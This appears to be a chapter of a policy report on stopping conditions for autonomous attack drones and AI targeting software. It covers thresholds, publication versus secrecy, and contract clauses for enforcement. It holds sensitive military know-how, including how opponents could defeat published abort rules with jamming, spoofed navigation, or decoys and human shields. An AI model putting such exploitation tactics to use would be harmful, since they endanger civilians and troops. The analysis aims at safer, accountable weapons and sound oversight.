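*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes a format close to what a standard would need. Each autonomous capability in a weapon gets a record with eleven headings, from intended uses and known risks to testing, training and deployment. Splitting a weapon into capabilities is useful because navigation and target recognition fail in different ways. But no heading covers what the weapon must do when something goes wrong.

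A stopping-condition entry would need seven parts. The table defines each part and fills it in for two products, using invented numbers. The evidence has to cover both false stops (halting when the system should have continued) and missed stops (continuing when it should have halted).

| Part of the entry | Strike drone on final approach | Software that proposes targets |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** (the circumstance to detect) | The vehicle in view no longer matches the one that the operator approved | The newest image of a proposed target is too old |
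| **Threshold** (the value that sets it off) | A match score below 0.90 in three consecutive camera frames, at ten frames a second | Ten minutes for a vehicle, 24 hours for a building |
| **Required response** | Turn away and climb. With a link, circle and ask the operator. Without one, or after 60 seconds with no answer, fly to the recovery point and land with the warhead safe | Take the target off the strike list, block the strike order, show the age of the image and request a new one |
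| **Maximum delay** | 0.2 seconds from the third low score to the start of the turn | Two seconds after the limit passes, with another check when a user presses the order button |
| **Who may override** | The operator, by approving the vehicle again on live video. Nobody may lower the threshold in flight | The officer with authority over the strike, for one target at a time and with a written reason |
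| **Record kept** | Scores, images, position, link status and software version, sent by radio where possible and stored on board | Image time, user, any override and its reason, software and model versions |
| **Evidence required** | Flights against swapped vehicles and decoys, with and without a link, in every listed terrain. Counts of false and missed stops. New tests after each change to the recognition software | Replays of old missions with altered image times, attempts to send the order from every screen, and a count of overrides during exercises |

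The delay matters because the drone cannot always turn away in time. At 50 metres a second, it covers up to 15 metres while the camera takes three frames, and another 10 before it begins to turn. If the turn needs 100 metres, a problem that arises in the last 125 metres, or 2.5 seconds, comes too late for the drone to avoid the target. The supplier should have to state that distance, because a commander planning an attack beside a busy road needs to know it. An operator's order to abort may have to come much earlier, because the delay between a person's decision and the weapon's action can be anything from milliseconds to minutes, according to Boulanin and colleagues.

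A drone that fails to stop when it should destroys its data on impact, so the only data recovered come from drones that stopped. Stumborg and colleagues concede that buyers may find it impossible to require logs from disposable systems. The army would then know far more about false stops than about missed stops, unless the drone transmitted its scores until impact or a second drone filmed the attack.

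For the targeting software, I would worry most about the override. The written reason is meant to make an officer pause, but a tired officer may soon type "urgent" every time. Counting the overrides would reveal this habit. If officers override nine stops in ten, either the ten-minute limit is wrong or the stop has become a formality.

### How strict to make the threshold

A stricter threshold prevents more missed stops but causes more false stops. Suppose an army's drones attempt 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are valid and 100 are invalid because the drone has targeted the wrong vehicle or civilians have come too close. The table compares two threshold settings.

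| Per 1,000 attempts | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid attempts stopped | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Missed stops | 5 | 1 |
| False stops | 90 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Valid attacks completed | 810 | 630 |
| Share of all stops that are false | 49% | 73% |

The stricter setting avoids four missed stops but causes 180 more false ones, or 45 for each missed stop avoided. If every false stop cost the army a €20,000 drone, avoiding one missed stop would cost €900,000. If the drones landed safely and flew again, the army would lose mostly time. A buyer that pays for drones that can return reliably after a stop can therefore set a stricter threshold.

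The army could also make up for the lost attacks by flying more. It would need about 1,286 attempts at the stricter setting to complete 810 valid attacks, and would still expect 1.3 missed stops instead of five.

The number of false stops per missed stop avoided depends heavily on where the drones fly. With these two settings, it is five times the ratio of valid to invalid attempts. That works out to 495 in an empty desert where 990 of 1,000 attempts are valid, and five in a town where only half are. These figures assume that the recognition software works equally well in both places, which it may not. Even so, a single threshold for every mission would make little sense, and an entry could let the commander choose one before launch from a range that testers have covered.

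False stops can also lead to deaths, since an interceptor that wrongly holds fire may let a missile reach a barracks. And an officer who finds that nearly three in four stops were mistaken will be tempted to override the next one without checking it.

The Department of Defense accepts that some risk will remain, and explains in its directive that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". If a specification demanded zero missed stops, the supplier would either build a drone that hardly ever attacks or make a promise it cannot keep.

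The accepted error rate also affects the trigger for withdrawing a fleet. At the looser setting, the drones miss 5 per cent of the stops they should make. A rule that grounded the fleet after one missed stop would probably take effect within the first 14 invalid attempts, or about 140 attempts overall. Better triggers would be a miss rate clearly above 5 per cent or a missed stop of a kind that never occurred in testing.

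### Where the entries could come from

A real product might need dozens of entries, and the CNA catalogue is a source of candidates. Stumborg and colleagues extracted 4,641 concerns from sources that included Pentagon policy, campaigns against autonomous weapons and work on self-driving cars. They removed duplicates and any concerns that autonomy did not cause or that nobody could measure or act on. That left 565 concerns in 13 categories, such as command and control, test adequacy, and mission duration and geographic extent.

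They phrased each concern as a question so that officials could easily turn it into a requirement. A question about whether a system can recognise a Red Cross or Red Crescent becomes a statement that it shall do so. Officials would discard questions that do not apply to their product, then separate essential requirements from desirable ones, much as Allenhöfer separates mandatory criteria from weighted ones.

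Some questions fit within the parts of an entry, such as whether the operator can set a minimum confidence level below which the system needs approval to act, whether a commander can override a system's decision not to act, and whether someone with delegated authority can do so.

A question turned into a requirement still needs numbers. A supplier could satisfy the Red Cross requirement with software that recognises a large, clean emblem in good light but misses a muddy one. A usable requirement would specify the size of the emblem, the distance, the light, the detection rate and what the drone must do when it detects one. The catalogue also dates from 2021, before targeting software included language models, so a buyer of something like Maven would have to add questions about them.

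CNA left the risks on its list unranked because their importance depends on the mission, but a buyer with limited time for testing still has to rank them.

### Which entries need the most scrutiny

The Pentagon's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, offers a method that Directive 3000.09 already requires weapon designers to follow. The standard ranks a hazard by its severity, from catastrophic to negligible, and by its probability. This works for a valve whose failure rate engineers can measure, but they cannot estimate software's reliability in the same way, according to a passage from the standard quoted by LDRA, a maker of software-testing tools. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware.

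The result is an index from 1 to 5, in which 1 demands the most work.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Autonomous" here means nothing else can step in to prevent an accident, and "influential" means the software only supplies information to the people making the decision. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2, they can leave out the code analysis. If they skip required tasks, the index determines the level of risk that officials must record for the hazard.

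A strike drone that completes its attack without a link falls under autonomous control, and the possible harm is catastrophic, so its stop function gets index 1. An independent safeguard, such as a separate timer that disarms the warhead, might justify a lower control category. But moving only to semi-autonomous control would not reduce the work, because that category also gets index 1 when the harm is catastrophic.

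Target-proposing software would probably count as influential and get index 3, even though its mistakes could kill just as many people. The lower ranking is reasonable only if the staff really check each proposal. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people approve a machine's choice of target without checking it, such systems could be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". A buyer could watch how staff use the software in exercises before classifying it. If officers approve most targets within a few seconds, the software should get the same scrutiny as the drone.

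## What can be published and what must stay secret

A drone would fly the same way whether the defence ministry published the contract's stopping conditions or kept them all confidential. Publication matters to people who are not party to the contract, including legislators, reporters, other suppliers, other buyers and the enemy.

### What publication adds

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, October 2026) describes findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to officials, the Pentagon's AI weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines. The auditors could compare the projects with written guidelines, and published stopping conditions would let outsiders make similar comparisons for a particular product.

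According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If targeting software proposed the school as a target, a public rule on using old data would have let legislators ask whether the rule covered the school's record and whether anyone overrode the rule. Without a public rule, they first have to find out what the software was supposed to do.

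Publishing requirements would give suppliers some certainty before they design anything. Goussac and Boulanin expect clear public requirements to spare suppliers and buyers repeated requests for documents. Bidders also receive confidential requirements, but a firm that hopes to enter the market may have finished its design by the time it sees them.

Germany can already ask Helsing and Stark in confidence what their attack drones do when they lose their communications link. If both firms published their answers, a country with a much smaller procurement office could compare them and copy the better wording into its own tender. The firms would also have to publish their test methods, since a 99 per cent pass rate against parked trucks in sunshine may be worth less than 95 per cent against moving decoys in rain. The wording would be easiest to reuse for software sold separately from the drone,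 though each buyer would still have to test the software on its own drones. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian firms are developing such software.

Under SIPRI's second recommendation, the state publishes the requirements. A ministry might announce that any attack drone it buys must stop at least 95 of 100 invalid attacks. This sets a minimum for products that may not exist yet, so an opponent learns little about any one weapon. A supplier's list would describe what a particular drone does when its link fails, which is more useful to both the public and an opponent. The recommendation also covers confidence thresholds, but it does not discuss how an opponent could use them.

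### How an opponent could use the list

Suppose a supplier publicly states that its drone flies home whenever it loses its link. An opponent could then stop an entire attack by placing jammers along the likely approach, because each drone would turn back when it came within range. The same jammers could stop another attack the next day.

Publishing exactly how long a drone must go without a signal before it turns back would make it easier to repel drones by jamming. For example, a directional jammer might be able to hold its beam on only one drone at a time and have a group within reach for 60 seconds. If its crew know that the drones turn back after three seconds without a signal, they can turn back 20. If they don't know and hold the beam on each drone for ten seconds to be sure, they can turn back only six.

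In Ukraine, jamming has already made it a serious disadvantage for a drone to simply return home when it loses its link. CSIS argues that the link to the operator is the critical weakness of today's drones and that most become useless once an enemy cuts it. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot who goes by Mex says he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI-assisted targeting. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a drone that loses its signal several times, displays a message that it is awaiting target confirmation, and locks on a few seconds later.

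Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI-assisted drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornet munitions at targets inside Russia in about three months of 2026, and most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. If the drones aborted their attacks whenever jamming cut the link to their operators, Ukraine would lose much of the advantage of AI guidance.

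Most of these drones probably do not choose their own targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that drones with machine learning still generally need an operator to identify the target. The Hornet may be an exception, since Janes says its tracking system can detect and engage targets autonomously.

An opponent can also fake the other triggers. If a drone aborts when it leaves its permitted area, false satellite-navigation signals could make it abort while it is still inside. Ukraine's long-range drones have some protection against this because they compare the ground below with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026).

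Publishing the signs that a drone uses to recognise civilians is more troubling. If opponents can read that the drone breaks off its attack when it sees three people within 15 metres of a vehicle, they can put three mannequins beside each truck. Less scrupulous opponents could use real people, so publication might endanger the civilians the rule is meant to protect. Decoys are already used in the war in Ukraine, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses them alongside the declining effect of jamming on AI-guided drones.

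Senator Gallego warned in a June letter that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops, to get a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. His letter did not discuss publication, but publishing a complete list of stopping conditions would also help adversaries plan such an incident, because they could look for situations the list leaves out.

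### What an opponent will learn anyway

An enemy can learn that a drone flies home when jammed by watching it happen a few times, and can learn more from wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall in Zaporizhzhia while apparently heading for a petrol station, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukraine's military and investigators examined this and other wrecks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. If they are right, they learned one of the most sensitive facts about the weapon without seeing any Russian document.

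The harm in publishing a condition is therefore the advantage an opponent gains by learning it earlier or more precisely. Publishing the general rule may give the opponent a head start of only days. Exact thresholds take longer to work out, because the opponent has to watch many flights in different circumstances, and the army can change the thresholds in the meantime.

Cryptographers have a similar principle, usually credited to the nineteenth-century linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. They assume the enemy knows how a cipher works and keep only the key secret. The comparison is imperfect because an opponent can estimate a drone's threshold by watching it, whereas watching encrypted messages should not reveal a good key. But the principle is still a sensible way to design a stop. If a drone is useful only while the enemy doesn't know its lost-link rule, the army should expect it to become useless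 soon after the first battle.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that Department of Defense policy requires weapons to work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. The department also requires a new senior review of a modified autonomous weapon if the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those considered in the original approval. Testers could assume that the adversary has read the published list.

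### Responses that give the opponent little

Changing how a drone responds to jamming can be more effective than keeping the rule secret. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 100 drones, 70 after an operator has approved a target and 30 before.

| Response to a lost link | Drones that continue | What remains to prevent a wrong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always break off | 0 | The drone leaves |
| Continue only against an approved target | 70 | The software checks that the target still matches |
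| Continue and choose a target if necessary | 100 | The software alone judges what to attack |

The second response lets most of the attacks continue and resembles what many Ukrainian drones already do. An opponent who reads about it would try to jam earlier, before the operator approves a target. If that raised the number of drones losing their link before approval from 30 to 50, the army would make 20 fewer attacks because of publication, though the drones might return and fly again. The response also reduces safety, because nobody can call off the other attacks once the link is lost. It is acceptable only if the on-board check works.

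If the drone detects possible civilians, it could circle while the operator checks the live video. A row of mannequins would then delay the attack by perhaps a minute. But if an opponent also jammed the link, the drone would have to break off without the operator's answer. No response solves this completely. The army can either accept that fakes will stop some attacks or let the drone attack when the figures may be real people.

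The United States has already made public a case in which losing the network does not necessarily stop a weapon. Directive 3000.09 exempts some automatic defences against missile and drone salvos from senior review, even if their human supervisor is elsewhere on the network. Such a weapon may still fire when the network goes down, according to Breaking Defense. An enemy who reads this has less reason to jam the network. But nobody can then intervene if the weapon makes a mistake, and Breaking Defense notes that Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003.

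### Which conditions survive publication

Publishing a condition is most harmful when an opponent can easily trigger it and benefits from the response. The table applies this test to the main conditions.

| Stopping condition | How an opponent could exploit it | Publish | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved software | Hardly at all without access to the drone | The whole rule | The credentials for approving versions |
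| Expired approval | Attack when the drones lock | That approvals expire | The dates |
| Time or area exceeded | Hide until the time runs out | That limits exist and what the drone does next | Each mission's limits and the recovery point |
| Lost link | Jam earlier | Whether the drone continues, and on what condition | How long a silence counts, and the route home |
| Target no longer matches | Disguise the vehicle after approval | The trigger and the test method | The match score and the recognition software |
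| Untested conditions | Move troops in fog or snow | That the drone stops outside tested conditions | The list of conditions |
| Signs of civilians | Use dummies or real people | That such signs halt an attack | The exact signs, numbers and distances |
| Surrender | Pretend to surrender | The signal | How the software recognises it |
| Old imagery in targeting software | Shoot down reconnaissance drones | The trigger and the response | The age limits |
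| Fleet withdrawal | Stage an incident | Who decides, and on what grounds | The number of failures that forces a withdrawal |

The software rule can safely be published almost in full because the enemy cannot easily trigger it. Limits on time and area can also be published in general form, much as governments have long published rules for self-deactivating mines and for destroying stray rockets. A rule that always sends the drone home when it loses its link cannot safely be published, though the opponent would soon discover it anyway. The detailed signs used to recognize civilians should stay secret, even though they are among the things the public would most like to check.

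Unlike most requirements, the surrender signal that a drone recognises has to be public, because soldiers can't use a signal they don't know. Publishing it also makes surrender easier to fake, so the drone should stay, hold its fire and keep the person in view while it contacts its operator.

If the thresholds are secret, the public can't tell whether a stop is strict enough. Publishing pass rates can partly make up for this. In the earlier example, the looser setting stopped 95 of 100 invalid attacks and wrongly stopped 90 of 900 valid ones. A supplier could publish both figures without revealing the match score that produced them. The first figure isn't enough on its own, because a drone that never attacked anything would get a perfect result.

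The published rates should come from ordinary test flights and combine several kinds of terrain. The rates of false stops under jamming or against decoys should appear only in the secret version, because they would show an opponent which tricks work. Breakdowns by terrain should also stay secret, because they would show where to use those tricks.

### Opponents without limits

Another objection is that an army that restrains its drones will lose to one that doesn't. CSIS says Russia has come closest to full autonomy with its V2U drone, without the ethical or regulatory limits that Western states accept. Just Security dates the V2U's deployment to February 2025 and reports that it can find and attack targets without an operator. A Western drone that breaks off where a V2U would continue will sometimes miss a valid target that the V2U would have hit.

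That is a disadvantage, but it comes from the limit itself, so keeping the limit secret would not remove it. The size of the Russian advantage is also uncertain, because the same CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

Predictable weapons also have military value. A commander who knows when a drone will break off an attack can plan a second wave, or send the drone close to friendly troops instead of keeping everyone well clear. CSIS, which wants the United States to move faster, still asks for evaluation that shows the military how an autonomous system behaves and "where it fails". Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first.

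This reply supports having stopping conditions more than it supports publishing them, because commanders can read a classified manual. Publication mainly helps people who can't, such as residents and legislators in a country that hosts the weapons. Gallego asked whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. A confidential briefing could reassure an allied government, but its parliament and voters would still have nothing to check.

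### Who could read the secret version

Legislators or auditors with security clearances could inspect the full list, including the thresholds and the drone's results against jamming. An auditor could then publish a short statement on whether the drone passed, how many entries the public version omits, and whether the omissions were justified. Legislators would also need an engineer to explain, for example, whether a match score of 0.90 is a strict threshold. The supplier would want protection for its trade secrets.

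The US Department of Defense publishes its general stopping rule but reveals very little about how Directive 3000.09 applies to particular weapons. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that, after the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to say whether any weapon had gone through it. They gave no explicit reason, although one official said that details of the process were "not unclassified".

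The Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" about autonomous weapons in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service noted in March that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct denial from the Pentagon.

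Congress has started to require more information for itself. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, part of the annual defence act, requires the Pentagon to report to Congress' defence committees every year until the end of 2029, with the first report due by 31 December 2025. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved, exempted from review or rejected, and those it is still reviewing. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* also requires the Pentagon to tell the committees about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it, its expected duration and a description of the weapon.

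Both laws already use tiers, with an unclassified document and an optional classified annex. DefenseScoop (2024) called the unclassified form notable for public transparency, though neither section requires anyone to publish the document. The Congressional Research Service's March primer, updated almost three months after the first report was due, describes the reporting duty but names no approved weapon.

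The reports also cover which weapons exist and their review status, but not the circumstances in which the weapons stop. Congress could add the public column of a stopping-condition list to the unclassified part and specify which details may go in the annex. If Congress didn't specify those details, the Pentagon could move almost everything into the annex, since Section 1061 lets the secretary decide when an annex is necessary.

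## How a requirement enters a contract and is enforced

An army may want its attack drones to abort an attack if the vehicle in view is no longer the one the operator approved. Suppliers don't have to meet this requirement until officials have put it in a tender, copied it into a contract and kept a way to reject drones that fail to meet it.

### One stopping condition from need to update

The statement of need describes the problem and leaves the solution open. In the earlier example, the need might be to hit vehicles despite jamming, without hitting any unapproved vehicle. The specification then sets numerical requirements. Using that example's figures, the drone must stop at least 95 of 100 invalid attacks, wrongly stop no more than 10 per cent of valid ones, and begin its turn within 0.2 seconds.

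Officials specify in the tender what evidence bidders must submit. A bidder's own test report costs the army nothing, but the bidder chose the terrain and the decoys. Flights on a government range cost more but let officials compare drones under the same conditions. The Pentagon's test manual for AI already requires government test data that are independent of the contractor's training data, according to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School. Without that separation, a drone could pass by recognising pictures from its training data.

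In the United States, a winning bid does not normally become part of the contract unless the contract incorporates it. A supplier whose bid promised a system that stops 99 times out of 100 may therefore be held only to the 95 in the specification. The contracting officer should write the higher figure into the contract, along with the test method used to measure it.

At acceptance, inspectors fly drones from the first batch before the army takes ownership. The contract has to define a pass, because chance can affect the result in a small sample. A drone with a true success rate of exactly 95 per cent would stop fewer than 95 attacks in nearly four out of ten tests of 100 staged attacks. A sensible supplier would either negotiate a lower pass mark for the test or build a drone comfortably better than the requirement.

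Six months later, the supplier retrains the recognition software on winter images. Match scores rise for every vehicle, including those that aren't the target, and a lorry that used to score 0.85 against the approved target now scores 0.92. The drone breaks off an attack only when the score is below 0.90, so it attacks the lorry, even though the supplier hasn't changed the stopping code. The contract therefore has to treat retraining as a change to the stopping condition.

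### Criteria that exclude and criteria that earn points

An army can apply both the mandatory and the weighted criteria that Allenhöfer proposes to a drone's ability to stop invalid attacks. It could exclude any drone that stops fewer than 95 of 100 and give points for doing better. If three firms bid, evaluators could score each out of 100 on price, performance and safety.

| | Bidder A | Bidder B | Bidder C |
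|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid attacks stopped | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Price score | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| Performance score | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Safety score | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Total with price at 50%, performance 40%, safety 10% | 82 | 76 | 86 |
| Total with price at 30%, performance 40%, safety 30% | 74 | 80 | 66 |

C fails the mandatory criterion, so it is eliminated whatever its total score. Of the other two, A wins when safety has a weighting of 10 per cent, and B wins when it has 30 per cent. They tie at 20 per cent if the extra weight for safety is taken from price. Without the mandatory criterion, C would win at the 10 per cent weighting despite having the worst stop of the three.

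Bidders can make the same calculation. If the army keeps announcing a 10 per cent weighting, B will notice that its extra testing lost it the contract and may spend less on testing next time.

American defence evaluators usually rate bids in words, such as "good" or "marginal", and announce which factors matter most. If safety ranks low among them, a less safe bidder can still win. Weighting is also useless when only one firm bids, as happened with the main Maven contract. In that case, only a mandatory criterion can change the outcome, and only if the army is willing to refuse the bid.

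### What the American routes allow

The Pentagon can buy the same drone under several kinds of agreement, and its powers differ greatly between them. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, compares these agreements. The table applies her comparison to stopping conditions and adds subcontractors.

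| Route | What the buyer can demand | How the duty reaches subcontractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negotiated contract (Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation) | Its own stopping conditions, tests and inspection rights | The main contractor must repeat listed clauses in its subcontracts |
| Commercial purchase (Part 12) | What sellers customarily offer, plus any extras that this seller accepts | Few clauses pass down by default, so the contract has to name this one |
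| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Only as the agreement provides |
| Subcontract through an integrator | Nothing directly from the subcontractor | The integrator has to obtain matching promises from its own suppliers |

Part 15 would work best for buying an attack drone because it gives officials the most freedom to write their own terms. But it is slow, and agencies often avoid it when they buy AI.

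Part 12 is the most common route for AI, partly because US law prefers commercial products. Under Part 12, contracts start from the supplier's standard terms. The army can ask a drone maker to publish its stopping conditions, but the maker may refuse or charge for it. According to Courtney, commercial licences can also restrict a product to particular programmes or users. Such a restriction might keep another service's testers from trying the stop themselves. The focus on customary terms could eventually help safety-minded buyers, because if several large customers obtained published stopping conditions, an American official could argue that suppliers customarily provide them.

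Some agencies add AI to software they already license, or order it under a schedule of terms negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. An official placing one order can change few of those terms, so a stopping clause has to go into the master agreement. The same is probably true of the Army's enterprise agreements with Palantir and Anduril.

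An other transaction agreement gives the parties a lot of freedom to set terms, but no standard clauses cover what they leave out. If the negotiators forget about retesting, the supplier may never have to retest. The buyer's best opportunity to secure a safety requirement comes at the end of a prototype project, because US law lets the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production without another competition, provided that it held one for the prototype. If the agreement defines success to include a reliable stop, a firm hoping to sell 10,000 drones has a strong incentive to meet that requirement.

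Losing bidders in an ordinary competition can help enforce a mandatory criterion by protesting to the Government Accountability Office if officials overlooked the winner's failure to meet it. The office generally doesn't review the award of other transaction agreements, so the Pentagon has more room to overlook such a failure in those awards.

If an integrator buys the recognition software from another firm, the government has no contract with that firm. The GSA's February draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), addressed this by making the main contractor responsible for the AI provider's compliance. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a June revision added separate clauses for the firm that trains a language model, the one that hosts it, the one that adapts it and the one that delivers the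 finished product.

Under the February approach, the army knows which firm to hold responsible for a failure. Separate clauses make each firm's duties clear, but the firms may argue over which of them caused a failure. A drone contract could combine the two approaches. The software firm would have to report each retraining, the radio maker would have to report changes to how its product detects a lost link, and the integrator would be responsible for whether the whole drone stops.

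The integrator also needs access to its suppliers' evidence. Tall, Mehrens and Evans, of the law firm Faegre Drinker, recommend that defence contracts require fail-safes and a human override, and extend audit rights and access to data logs down the supply chain. Without that access, an integrator could promise the army test results that its supplier refuses to hand over.

Anyone drafting these terms now has to keep track of changes to the procurement rules. The law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* reports that formal rulemaking on 20 parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation began on 23 June 2026. Another proposal would clarify which clauses contractors must pass to commercial subcontractors, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Launch Revolutionary Acquisition Rule Cleanup*.

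### A sample clause

The GSA's work is a useful model, even though the agency mainly serves civilian offices and its June revision covers only language models that process government data. In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms still objected to parts of that revision (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). On 1 October the agency issued a clause for use ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October and includes some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026).

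The February draft comes closest to what a drone contract needs, but two of its terms would have to change. It let contractors report a change that weakened safety guardrails up to seven days after they identified it, so the weaker version could already be in use. Its 72-hour rule for incident reports relied on a federal definition written for information security, so a drone hitting the wrong vehicle might not count as an incident if its software was intact.

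A clause for stopping conditions could be as short as this:

> 1. *Publication.* The Contractor shall publish Part A of the attached list of stopping conditions within 30 days of award and keep it up to date. Part B is confidential, and the Government decides what it contains.
> 2. *Test evidence.* Before each delivery, the Contractor shall provide the results of all its tests of the stopping conditions, including failed tests, and certify that the results are complete and accurate. The Government may repeat any test or run its own.
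> 3. *Notice of changes.* The Contractor shall give 30 days' written notice of any change to software, training data or hardware that could affect a stopping condition, and shall not install the change without the Government's written approval. The Government may shorten the notice period in an emergency.
> 4. *Incident reports.* The Contractor shall report every missed stop, and any unexplained rise in false stops, within 72 hours of learning of it, and shall preserve the related records.
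> 5. *Retesting.* After a change under paragraph 3 or an incident under paragraph 4, the Contractor shall repeat every affected test, at its own cost unless the Government requested the change. The Government may suspend use and withhold payment until the system passes.
> 6. *Subcontracts.* The Contractor shall include paragraphs 2 to 5 in each subcontract for a component on which a stopping condition depends.

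Paragraph 2 requires suppliers to report failed tests because a supplier could otherwise run the same trial five times and submit only the best result. It does not require source code or model weights, which the GSA's June revision let contractors withhold. The reports under paragraph 4 could also go into the incident repository proposed in the Senate. The emergency exception in paragraph 3 is risky because an army at war may call every update an emergency, but a fixed 30-day wait could leave drones without a defense against a new jammer.

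### Which changes should trigger a new review

Allenhöfer would require a new legal review once a system's functions change "beyond a certain threshold", but does not specify the threshold. The size of an update is a poor guide, because changing one number can disable a stop, while a new menu may involve thousands of lines of code and not affect any stop. A contract could instead list the changes that matter and what each one requires.

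| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New menus or corrected spelling | The supplier's routine checks |
| Retrained or replaced recognition software | Tests of every stop that uses its scores, in every approved terrain |
| New camera, processor or radio | Tests of recognition, reaction time and the response to a lost link |
| Match threshold outside the tested range | Counts of false and missed stops at the new setting |
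| Same software in a new role, such as attacks in towns | Tests in those conditions and a new legal review |
| No change for a year | A sample of the original tests, with the enemy's current vehicles and decoys |

An overall pass rate can hide the effect of retraining. Suppose the old and new software each stop 95 of the same 100 invalid attacks. The old version failed to recognise five lorries in fog, and the new one recognises those but fails to recognise five buses in daylight. A report that gave only the pass rate would show no change, so testers need to look at every attack that the old version stopped and the new one did not.

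That comparison requires access to both versions at once. The GSA's February draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide this overlap, with 30 days of access to a major successor model before they withdrew the old one, and 15 days for a minor one. The overlap would be especially valuable for targeting software that relies on a model hosted by its developer, because the developer could otherwise replace the model before the staff had tested the new one.

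Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 made the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release a "primary procurement criterion". Courtney reports that the services' security approvals alone routinely take three to six months. He proposes a 72-hour automated check for office chatbots, a 15-day review for uses such as logistics, and the full test process for weapons and targeting. Under his scheme, the drone would keep its old software until the new version had passed.

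The same memorandum created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, so the board could waive a retesting duty that exists only in Pentagon policy. Writing the duty into the contract makes it somewhat safer, because the supplier has then promised to carry it out, although the government can still agree to drop it.

Some failures develop without any update to the system. Courtney notes that the Pentagon's test manual requires programme managers to have a process for detecting and responding to changes in performance after fielding. He proposes adding an annual update of the evidence that each system is trustworthy enough for its use.

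### Remedies when a system fails

Refusing delivery is usually the simplest remedy. American buyers can normally reject goods that do not meet the contract, or make the supplier correct them at its own expense. They have fewer rights once they accept the goods, except in cases of fraud or hidden defects. If the army accepted its drones in July and discovered in January that they do not stop over snow, it could argue that the defect was hidden, but the supplier would reply that the army could have asked for a winter test.

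The army can also withhold money if the contract ties payment to the stop. Suppose it orders 1,000 drones for $20 million and keeps back 20 per cent until they pass the tests. The supplier then has $4 million at stake, probably much more than another round of tests would cost. If the contract pays for each drone delivered, whatever the test results, the army has far less leverage.

Termination is slower and harder to threaten convincingly. The government normally has to give the supplier notice and time to fix the problem. If it then terminates for default, it can charge the supplier the extra cost of buying elsewhere. But if a court later finds that the termination was not justified, the government usually has to pay as though it had cancelled for its own convenience. Good test records also protect the government, because they help it prove that the supplier defaulted.

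The government sometimes wins disputes over contract termination. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a contractor's challenge after an appeals panel upheld the Navy's right to cancel a fixed-price contract over staffing failures (Law360, *High Court Denies Review Of Navy Contract Termination Suit*). But an army at war may have no other drone to buy. A supplier that knows this has little reason to fear termination, and withholding the next order may work better.

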